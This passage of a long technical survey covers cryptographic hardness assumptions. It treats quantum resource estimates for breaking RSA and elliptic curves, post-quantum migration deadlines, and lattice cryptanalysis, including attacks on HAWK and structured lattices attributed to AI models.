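In the earlier example, the secret is the logarithm of 85 to base 2 modulo 107, which is 76. The attacker computes f(x, y) = 2^x · 85^y in superposition. Since 85 = 2^76, this equals 2^(x + 76y), so raising y by 1 has the same effect as raising x by 76. The function therefore has the same value along a slanted line, and Fourier transforms on both registers reveal the slope, which gives the secret logarithm.

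The method works in any group whose elements a computer can multiply efficiently. It doesn't need small primes, a pairing or any other special feature, so well-chosen elliptic curves have no advantage over finite fields. Shoup's lower bound doesn't apply because it limits how many matches a classical algorithm can find among elements it has computed one by one.

Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad later used logarithms to reduce the computation needed for factoring. If N = pq, every g that shares no factor with N satisfies g^((p−1)(q−1)) = 1 modulo N. Multiplying out the exponent gives N + 1 − (p + q), so g^(N+1) = g^(p+q) modulo N. The attacker can compute the left-hand side, and its logarithm to base g is p + q, provided the powers of g don't repeat before that. For N = 8,051, the example from the first section, the logarithm is 180. The primes are the solutions of p² − 180p + 8,051 = 0, which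 are 83 and 97. This variant needs exponents totalling about 1.5 times the length of N, instead of twice.

### Why ciphers and hash functions lose much less

A well-designed shared-key cipher has no known period to find, so a quantum attacker has to search for the key. In 1996 Lov Grover published a method that searches 2^k keys in about 2^(k/2) steps. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better by only testing candidate keys, so a substantially faster attack would have to exploit the cipher's design.

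Grover's algorithm would find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. But these steps have to run one after another, and each involves computing the whole cipher on error-corrected hardware. At an optimistic one microsecond per step, the search would take about 585,000 years. Splitting it among a thousand machines would make it only about 32 times faster, compared with a thousand times for a classical search. For users who want a larger margin, a 256-bit key brings the number of steps back up to about 2^128.

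NIST therefore expects to keep the ciphers it approves at 128 bits or more, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Grover's method gives the same limited speed-up for finding an input that produces a given hash value. It is at most a weakening on the scale of damage from the first section.

### An assumption has to name its machine

Shor's discovery showed that factoring is not hard for quantum computers, but it made the problem no easier for the computers that existed at the time. The claim that factoring is hard is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of computer.

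A quantum computer also reduces how much a longer RSA key helps. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, counts the Toffoli gates a quantum attack requires. These three-qubit operations account for most of the attack's work. Going from a 2,048-bit to a 3,072-bit key roughly triples the count, from 6.5 billion to 19 billion. By standard estimates, the same change raises classical security from 112 to 128 bits, which makes a classical attack about 65,000 times harder. Shor's algorithm would break RSA completely on a sufficiently large quantum computer, because doubling the key length increases the attacker's work only about sixfold.

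A good 256-bit elliptic curve is harder for a classical attacker to break than 2,048-bit RSA but easier for a quantum attacker, because the quantum attack on the curve works with shorter numbers.

Relying on RSA now requires an assumption about engineering as well as one about mathematics. Number theorists can test whether a faster classical algorithm exists, but whether a large quantum computer will exist in 2035 depends on physicists, manufacturers and budgets.

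### How large a machine would be needed

Physical qubits make errors too often for a long calculation, so designers spread each reliable unit, called a logical qubit, over many physical ones and repeatedly check for errors. The time one round of checks takes is called the cycle time. The most studied method is the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid and needs connections only between neighbours. The estimates below all assume that about one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong.

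| Date | Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Other hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle |
| May 2025 | Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026 | Iceberg Quantum | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections, 1-microsecond cycle |
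| March 2026 | Google Quantum AI | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle |
| March 2026 | Oratomic | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| March 2026 | Oratomic | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |

Gidney and Ekerå list a 2012 estimate of a billion qubits, which assumed the same error rate and cycle time. The thousandfold fall since then is mostly due to better methods rather than more generous assumptions about hardware.

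Part of the fall in the number of qubits required between 2019 and 2025 comes from allowing a longer running time. The 2019 paper includes a slower design that uses 16 million qubits and takes six days, while Gidney's 2025 calculation comes to about 900,000 qubits and five days. At similar running times, the number of qubits therefore fell about 18-fold.

Better algorithms account for much of the reduction. The 2019 design needed about three logical qubits for each bit of N, or roughly 6,200. In 2024 three French researchers found a way to avoid storing any full-length intermediate result. In Gidney's version, the computer works modulo one 21-bit prime at a time and adds each contribution to a 33-bit running total. The total is approximate but accurate enough to reveal the period, and this method needs about 1,400 logical qubits. The French design needed about two trillion Toffoli gates,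 which Gidney cut to 6.5 billion.

Better error correction also contributed. Most of the 1,400 logical qubits are idle at any moment, and Gidney stores the idle ones using 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. Without this denser storage, his machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) give Google's estimate for elliptic curves in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One version of their attack uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about one seventieth as many gates as in Gidney's estimate for RSA. They kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof concerns a circuit that adds points on Bitcoin's curve, tested on 9,000 random inputs. Their estimate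 that the attack needs half a million physical qubits still depends on assumptions about hardware.

The estimates that breaking RSA would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits assume machines that are harder to build. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, replace the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. They argue that the connections can stay short and that several kinds of hardware could support them. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need up to ten connections, and that the codes have not been simulated extensively and lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the work serious and its claim plausible, but said in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000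 physical qubits* that he had not verified the details.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that uses lasers to move atoms so that any two can interact. One of its codes stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones. The whole machine, with 11,961 physical qubits, could find an elliptic-curve key in about 264 days. The ten-day version in the table assumes the machine can perform 130 Toffoli gates at once, and the paper calls that estimate preliminary. This version also requires a cycle time of one millisecond, whereas a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds.

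The French company Alice & Bob uses qubits that largely suppress one of the two main kinds of error. It estimates that 22,593 of them could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in 3.14 days, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*, which notes that the study has not yet been peer reviewed. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes 100 years without an error of that kind, but the company has reached an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News's *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With an interval of about an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

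### What existing machines can do

Cain and colleagues report that by March 2026, experiments with neutral atoms had carried out error-corrected operations on systems of up to about 500 physical qubits. Researchers had also trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but had not computed with them. IBM's Condor, a superconducting machine, has 1,121 qubits, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. These are all counts of physical qubits, and a machine needs many physical qubits to make one reliable logical qubit.

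No publicly known quantum computer has broken a key in actual use. In its report of 27 October 2026, NIST still said that nobody had built a quantum computer capable of this. Breaking a real key would take more qubits and, in most of the designs above, days of continuous operation with error correction working throughout.

### Messages recorded now and decrypted later

In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the two public values travel over the network along with the encrypted messages. An eavesdropper who records everything can derive the key once a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists. Upgrading the software later does not protect conversations already recorded.

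The time available therefore depends on how long the data must stay secret. If an organisation stops using vulnerable encryption at the end of 2030 but its last messages must remain confidential for 20 years, those messages are safe only if no attacker has a suitable machine before 2051. An attacker gains nothing by recording a password that expires tomorrow and decrypting it years later.

Signatures are different because a forger needs the machine while people still accept the old key. The machine's speed can also matter. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a superconducting computer could do the first half of the attack in advance, then find a Bitcoin private key about nine minutes after its public key appears. The network records a new block of transactions every ten minutes on average, so the thief would have a slightly less than 41 per cent chance of redirecting a payment in time. A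 machine that takes ten days would be too slow for this, but it could still steal coins whose public keys have been visible for years. It couldn't steal coins whose owners have published only a hash of the key, because Shor's algorithm doesn't invert hash functions.

### Deadlines for replacing the old systems

NIST will deprecate public-key methods vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that users may keep a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the specified purpose. An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the US government's most sensitive civilian systems, which must change how they establish encryption keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign by the end of 2031. The encryption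 deadline comes first because messages recorded now could be decrypted later with a quantum computer.

The NSA has a separate schedule for national security systems. New purchases must comply from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The agency's plan, as quoted in Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*, requires quantum-resistant signatures on software and firmware by 2030 and gives 2035 as the expected completion date for the whole transition. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* puts the agency's individual deadlines between 2030 and 2033.

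Some companies plan to move sooner. SecureWorld's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) reports that Google aims to finish in 2029. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has the same target. It says that more than 65 per cent of the human traffic it receives already uses post-quantum encryption, but upgrading signatures and certificates will take longer.

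### Doubts about the timetable

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust a precise date. The estimates describe machines that have not been built, and Gidney and Ekerå warn of large systematic uncertainties. Building a few hundred good qubits does not show that half a million will work together. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (Bagourd, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much smaller current machines are than those in the resource estimates. Mainstream forecasts for a code-breaking machine range from five to twenty years, according to Mondaq. Gidney does not expect one by 2030, and in 2025 he saw no way to reduce his qubit estimate another tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions.

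Sceptics can also point out that public demonstrations of Shor's algorithm have handled only tiny numbers. Babbush and colleagues reply that these demonstrations may give poor warning. The main obstacle is making error correction work at scale, and a team that managed this might soon go from breaking a 32-bit elliptic curve to breaking a 256-bit one. It might also not publish the result. The small demonstrations are therefore little reassurance, but this argument doesn't show that a large machine is close.

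Moving too quickly is also risky, because the replacements have had less time under attack than RSA. A user who had switched to SIKE alone to avoid a possible future break of RSA would have been left with a broken scheme in 2022. Combining an old scheme with a new one in a hybrid reduces this risk but requires extra computation and data.

Organisations have reason to start the transition now even if a capable quantum computer arrives later than optimists expect. NIST says earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, so an organisation that waits for a convincing demonstration would probably finish too late. Gidney supports the 2030 and 2035 dates for a similar reason, writing that he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

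## Lattice assumptions and the cost of algebraic structure

Most of the systems now replacing RSA and elliptic curves rely on lattices. In 2024 NIST published its two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices with added algebraic symmetry, which keeps keys short but might also help an attacker. In 2026 AI systems found two new attacks that exploit such symmetry. One weakened a candidate signature scheme so badly that its designers withdrew it. The other, a quantum attack, applies to the type of lattice used in the standards but is far slower than older attacks at the sizes in use.

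### Short vectors and noisy equations

A lattice has many bases, and some make its short vectors much easier to find than others do. For example, the vectors (11, 13) and (9, 10) generate the same lattice as the shorter vectors (−1, 2) and (3, 1), the first of which is 4 × (11, 13) − 5 × (9, 10). The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector of a lattice from an arbitrary basis. This is easy in two dimensions, but every known algorithm takes exponential time as the dimension grows. Cryptography usually relies on an approximate version, in which the attacker succeeds by finding any nonzero vector within a certain factor of the shortest. Encryption schemes need this to be hard for factors much smaller than the one the LLL algorithm guarantees.

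Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of recovering a secret vector from linear equations whose right-hand sides carry small random errors. Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives an example with two unknowns modulo 11:

- 5s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 6
- s₁ − 3s₂ ≈ 4
- 4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 6

The secret is (2, 3). The exact right-hand sides would be 5, 4 and 7, so the errors are 1, 0 and −1. Without errors, any two of these equations would give the secret. An attacker who treats the first two as exact gets (8, 5), which is off by 5 in the third. The example is too small to have a unique answer, since five of the 121 possible secrets fit with errors of at most 1. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, and their designers choose parameters so that almost certainly only one secret fits.

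The secret works as a trapdoor. To send one bit, a sender adds up some of the public equations. Adding the first and third gives 9s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 1 modulo 11. The sender transmits this sum unchanged for a 0, or adds 5, about half the modulus, to the right-hand side for a 1. The receiver uses the secret to compute 9 × 2 + 9 × 3, which leaves a remainder of 1, and checks whether the right-hand side is close to 1 or to 6. An eavesdropper can't compute the exact value, so can't tell whether the bit is 0 or 1.

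LWE is also a lattice problem. The possible exact right-hand sides form a lattice, generated here by (5, 1, 4), (2, −3, 7) and the vectors with 11 in one position and zeros elsewhere. The secret corresponds to the lattice point (5, 4, 7), which is close to the vector of published right-hand sides, (6, 4, 6). At real sizes, the correct point is much closer to the published vector than any other lattice point is. A common attack adds the published vector to the basis, which makes the difference between the two, (1, 0, −1), an unusually short vector in a slightly larger lattice.

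### How rings and modules shorten keys

FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme that uses LWE without added structure. Its smallest version has a random matrix of 640 × 640 numbers, which would take 768,000 bytes. The public key instead contains a short seed from which anyone can regenerate the matrix, but both parties still have to compute with the full matrix.

A structured scheme builds a large matrix from a few numbers by treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial. If x⁴ counts as −1, multiplying 3 + 5x + 2x² + 7x³ by x gives −7 + 3x + 5x² + 2x³. The coefficients of these two polynomials, (3, 5, 2, 7) and (−7, 3, 5, 2), are the first two columns of the matrix. Two more multiplications by x complete a 4 × 4 matrix, so four numbers determine all 16 entries. With 256 coefficients, the scheme needs 256 times fewer numbers than the full matrix contains, and there are very fast methods for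 multiplying such polynomials.

A power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n consists of polynomials with integer coefficients under the rule xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. In Ring-LWE the secret is one such polynomial, and each equation between polynomials gives n ordinary equations. In Module-LWE the secret consists of k such polynomials, where k is the rank. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes Module-LWE as a range from Ring-LWE, at rank 1, to plain LWE, at degree 1.

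| Scheme | Degree n | Rank k | Unknowns (n × k) | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 1 | 640 | 640 | 9,616 bytes |
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 512 | 800 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 | 768 | 1,184 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,568 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,312 bytes |
| NewHope-1024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,824 bytes |

NIST dropped NewHope, a Ring-LWE candidate, in 2020. FrodoKEM's smallest public key is 12 times as long as ML-KEM's, even though both store the matrix as a seed. One polynomial equation in ML-KEM hides 256 bits of a message. A plain equation in FrodoKEM can hide only a few, so FrodoKEM needs eight secret vectors and a right-hand side for each.

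### Attacks that ignore the structure

Kyber's designers estimated the security of the scheme, which became ML-KEM, as if its lattices had no algebraic structure. In an analysis that the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes critically, they justified this by noting that the best known attacks did not use that structure. Those attacks are slow, but they have improved considerably.

Most lattice attacks use a block version of LLL, which takes β basis vectors at a time, finds a shortest vector in the β-dimensional lattice they define, and moves on to the next block. Larger blocks lead to shorter vectors, but searching each block takes about 2^(cβ) steps, for some constant c. The search usually uses sieving, which collects an enormous number of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that lie close together to get shorter ones. Researchers have lowered c mainly by finding close pairs faster. Attacking ML-KEM-512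 requires blocks of about 400 dimensions.

| Year | Best exponent c for sieving | Bits at β = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.415 | 166 |
| 2011 | 0.384 | 154 |
| 2013 | 0.378 | 151 |
| 2014 | 0.337 | 135 |
| 2016 | 0.292 | 117 |

The last column counts only the main term, which leaves out the enormous memory that sieving needs. The exponent has not fallen since 2016, and quantum search lowers it only to about 0.26. But attacks have improved in other ways. In 2018 Léo Ducas showed that a sieve in a somewhat smaller dimension is enough. By his formula, an attacker can skip about 36 of 400 dimensions, which lowers the attack estimate by roughly ten bits. In 2022 an Israeli government research group claimed a further improvement that would put Kyber slightly below NIST's thresholds. A year later Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that some of the assumptions behind that claim were wrong.

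These attacks weaken lattice schemes gradually, and designers can compensate by using larger dimensions. They affect FrodoKEM as much as ML-KEM, so they give no reason to prefer either. But a lattice scheme's security level is clearly less settled than that of a good elliptic curve, for which the best published attack at real sizes is still Pollard's from 1978.

### Quantum attacks on ideal lattices

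The structure first proved dangerous at rank 1. An ideal is a set of ring elements closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. The simplest kind consists of all multiples of one element g, called a generator. An ideal is also a lattice, since its elements are lists of coefficients.

In 2009 Craig Gentry used ideal lattices to build the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published a more practical version in 2010. Its private key was a generator of an ideal, with small coefficients, and its public key described the ideal without revealing this generator.

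An attacker can find the private key in two stages. First, a quantum algorithm related to Shor's finds some generator of the ideal, usually with huge coefficients. This generator is the private one multiplied by a unit, an element whose inverse is also in the ring. The attacker can then remove the unit with an ordinary computer.

The numbers a + b√2, with whole a and b, show how this works. Apart from signs, their units are the powers of 1 + √2. Suppose the private generator is 5 + √2 and the attacker has found 45 + 32√2. The attacker computes this number's value, then computes it again with √2 replaced by −√2. The sizes of the two values are about 90.25 and 0.255, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 5.87. Each factor of 1 + √2 adds about 1.763 to this logarithm. Since 5.87 / 1.763 is about 3.33, the attacker rounds to 3, divides 45 + 32√2 by (1 + √2)³ and gets 5 + √2.

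In a ring of higher degree, the logarithms of the units form a lattice in many dimensions. Rounding to a nearby lattice point is usually hard, but for power-of-two cyclotomic rings mathematicians know an unusually good basis for the lattice of logarithms. In 2014 researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ sketched the attack and said it had made them abandon a scheme of their own. By 2016 other teams had analysed both stages and shown that the attack runs in quantum polynomial time. The attack gives anyone with a large quantum computer a total break of Smart and Vercauteren's version of Gentry's scheme, and of Gentry's scheme itself when the private key is a short generator in such a ring.

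In 2017 Ronald Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the method to cyclotomic-ring ideals that have no short generator. Their quantum algorithm finds a vector within a factor of about 2^(√n) of the shortest, which is still too large to threaten encryption but improves on the factor of about 2^n guaranteed by earlier polynomial-time methods.

None of this broke Ring-LWE. Although its secret is a single polynomial, each equation also contains an unknown error, and the resulting lattice is a module of rank at least 2. The module's elements are lists of polynomials, and no single element generates the whole module, so the attacker has no generator to take the logarithm of. Kyber's designers used two to four secret polynomials, partly as a precaution against attacks on Ring-LWE. But a good enough attack on Ring-LWE would also work against higher ranks. *Beyond LWE* cites a proof by Martin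 Albrecht and Amit Deo that an attacker can convert Module-LWE of rank k and modulus q into Ring-LWE with the much larger modulus q^k.

Researchers also made lattice reduction faster at higher rank. Kirchner, Espitau and Fouque's *Fast Reduction of Algebraic Lattices over Cyclotomic fields* uses the smaller rings inside a cyclotomic ring to reduce rank-2 modules very quickly. But the vectors it finds can be about 2^n times longer than the shortest, which is far too long to break a standard key.

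### HAWK's hidden symmetry

HAWK, the signature scheme mentioned in the first section, uses rank-2 modules but relies on a different problem, lattice isomorphism. The attacker knows the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them, but not which way they point. In the plane, for example, the private basis might be (1, 2) and (2, 3), which generates all points with whole-number coordinates. The public key would contain only the dot products of these vectors with themselves, 5 and 13, and with each other, 8. The attacker looks for a combination of length 1. Twice the first vector minus the second has squared length 4 × 5 − 4 × 8 + 13 = 1, and since its coordinates are whole numbers, it must lie along one of the axes. HAWK-512 has 1,024 dimensions, and the search requires block reduction.

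Researchers had already broken this problem in other rings. A 2024 attack worked only when all the roots of the polynomial defining the ring were real. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, extended it to polynomials with at least one real root. The polynomial defining HAWK's rings, xⁿ + 1, has no real roots because n is even.

The new attack uses an automorphism, a symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself without changing any lengths. Cryptographers already knew that multiplying by x is such a symmetry. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding another suitable one would lead to an attack, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattices had one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one and used it to speed up the search for the private key. The attack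 needs blocks of only about half the previous dimension. The computation a block requires grows exponentially with its dimension, so this roughly halves the security level.

For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, the expected number of operations needed for the attack fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the published key-recovery code works only on this version. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic says that larger keys remain impractical to break. But its announcement gives no figures for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, the sizes proposed for actual use, so it doesn't show how much security margin they have left.

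Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. They surveyed the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two eventually agreed that the attack succeeded. Their supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks.

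Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. HAWK had been the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in NIST's third round, according to The Hacker News, and had survived two years of expert review. The attack doesn't apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, whose public keys aren't made of lengths and angles. But it is evidence that people can miss a useful symmetry in a ring they have studied for years, especially since the attack mostly combined known tools.

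### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices and credited the results to a Claude research model. The main paper presents quantum algorithms for several kinds of lattice, including modules of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It gets its speed from the algebraic structure, which the standard attacks ignore.

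For modules of rank k over a ring of degree n, CIRG gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank, and the formula leaves out factors that are polynomial in the input length. If the rank is fixed and only the degree grows, this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. If the rank grows, the running time grows exponentially in poly(k).

With base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²). The exponent is 64 at n = 256 and 256 at n = 65,536, so it grows fourfold while the degree grows 256-fold. At a fixed rank, the exponent of the older attacks grows roughly in proportion to n, so the new algorithm must be faster once n is large enough. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, under assumptions that favour the attacker. That estimate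 implies that the rank and the other factors hidden in the formula raise the exponent at n = 256 from 64 to well over 1,000.

Many news pages have lost the superscript and print this number as 21000. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) also describes it as a number of qubits, while CIRG's figure is a number of operations. The misprint reverses the meaning, because breaking RSA takes billions of operations even on a quantum computer, and an attack that took 21,000 would make ML-KEM by far the weaker of the two.

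The attack is also poorly suited to the way ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels, which is by increasing the rank while keeping the degree at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. He names FN-DSA, a signature scheme that uses rings of degree 512 or 1,024, as a third scheme whose security estimates need to be re-examined.

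Homomorphic encryption is more exposed to this kind of scaling because its efficient schemes use Ring-LWE, often with degrees between 8,192 and 65,536. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, considers two widely used schemes, BFV and CKKS, to be affected, but not GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain LWE. CIRG does not estimate the resources the attack would need at these sizes.

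Anthropic also published Lean proofs of the main claims, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports. The proofs make an error in the reasoning much less likely. This matters because other researchers had found fatal flaws in the quantum attacks on lattices that Yilei Chen announced in 2024 and Simon announced in 2026. But Lean checks only the formal statements it is given, and Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to a file in Anthropic's repository that lists where those statements differ from the papers. Lean also can't establish that an attack would be practical, and no one can test this by experiment because, as Ryan told the Wall Street Journal, the machines the attack needs don't exist.

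CIRG distinguishes this algorithm from recent attacks that use the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices. Their running time grows more slowly, but they have no demonstrated effect at the sizes used in practice. The same is true of the elliptic curve algorithms that build on the same refutation.

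### Unstructured lattices

The other three papers are more reassuring about lattices without added structure. According to MeriTalk, they contain results on how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and more precise estimates of how well existing techniques work. CIRG says some of these findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured schemes. Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream schemes, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of schemes such as FrodoKEM, although a failed search gives less assurance than a proof would.

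A different line of quantum attacks has come fairly close to plain LWE. It uses the dihedral coset problem, in which the attacker receives many quantum states, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by the same secret. Measuring a state gives only one random number, so the attacker must combine states to learn the secret. In 2002 Regev showed that a sufficiently noise-tolerant solution would solve certain lattice problems, and later work proved that LWE is equivalent to a version of the dihedral coset problem with superpositions of more than two numbers.

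The algorithm in Ngo's talk, from 2025, solves this longer version in quasi-polynomial time when the modulus is a power of two. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) extends the approach to other moduli with only small prime factors and credits ChatGPT-5.6 Sol with the main result. Neither algorithm breaks LWE, because both need a quasi-polynomial number of states and the known conversion from LWE supplies only a polynomial number. An attacker would need either an algorithm that works with fewer states or a conversion that supplies more. Nobody knows how to do either, but this is a specific technical gap that someone might close.

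### A harmless result or a warning about structure

Many people dismissed the November papers as irrelevant to security. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, called them a "nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Specialists took the mathematics more seriously but agreed that nobody was in immediate danger. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT and a member of CIRG, told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. Ryan advised organisations using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change of keys or software was a greater risk than the attack.

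Aaronson was much more pessimistic. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written just before the main paper appeared, he said that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He had wondered for years why NIST did not simply accept longer keys in exchange for less structure, and had asked people, "why dance on the ledge?" After the paper came out, he added that the computation required grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the algorithm. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces this qualification.

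These two readings concern different hardness assumptions. One is that nobody can break ML-KEM-512 in fewer operations than the older attacks need, and the new algorithm doesn't affect that assumption. The other is that Module-LWE of fixed rank stays about as hard as plain LWE as the degree grows, even for a quantum computer, which is false if the result is correct.

The failure of the second still weakens the evidence for the first. Security estimates for ML-KEM have always used attacks on unstructured lattices, because no attack that used the structure did better. That is still true at degree 256, but it no longer holds for these lattices in general. CIRG doesn't know whether the improvements it expects will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic holds a similar view. It still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but says its long-term confidence in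 structured lattices has fallen.

The history of ideal lattices supports some caution. Researchers first broke special cases there too, and the attacks spread to more general ideals within a few years. But those attacks have not reached the higher ranks used in the standards, and the new algorithm's dependence on rank suggests that the remaining difficulty comes from rank. A method that removed most of that dependence would be much more alarming than one that only improved the constants.

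For now, protecting against such a discovery adds fairly little overhead. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 768 bytes to a public key and doubles the rank, the parameter that most increases the computation the new attack needs. FrodoKEM removes the algebraic structure but needs a key of at least 9,616 bytes, which may be acceptable for a long-lived connection but not for a small device. CIRG also encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and asks NIST to standardise more varied schemes even if they are less efficient. The Block reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake would use hash functions instead of lattices for signatures.

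Hardly anyone took the result as a reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that in early December Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum encryption. By Google's estimate, a quantum attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^26 Toffoli gates, whereas the new attack on ML-KEM-512 would take more than 2^1,000 operations.

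## Assumptions that have lasted for decades

RSA, DES and McEliece's encryption scheme date from the 1970s, whereas LWE dates only from 2005. The three older schemes have held up in different respects, though people often cite such age as evidence of strength. A typical RSA key today is nearly five times as long as the one its inventors offered as a challenge in 1977. The design of DES has held up, but its key is now too short to be secure. McEliece's scheme had arguably the best record of any public-key system until August 2026, and researchers now disagree about how much of that record still counts as evidence of its strength.

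### RSA-129 and its 40 quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American* and printed a challenge from its inventors, who offered $100 for decrypting a message encrypted with a 129-digit (426-bit) modulus now known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers lent them some 1,600 computers for eight months.

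Mathematical progress explains little of the gap between the estimate of 40 quadrillion years to factor RSA-129 and the eight months it took volunteers, who finished in 1994. In 1978 RSA's inventors published a formula for the running time of the best factoring method they knew. For RSA-129, it gives roughly 20,000 years on a machine performing a million operations a second. The volunteers used about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions a second, so the formula was right to within a factor of about four. The estimate of 40 quadrillion years did not follow from it. By 1994, thousands of machine-years of computing could now be done in eight months.

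### How the sieves work

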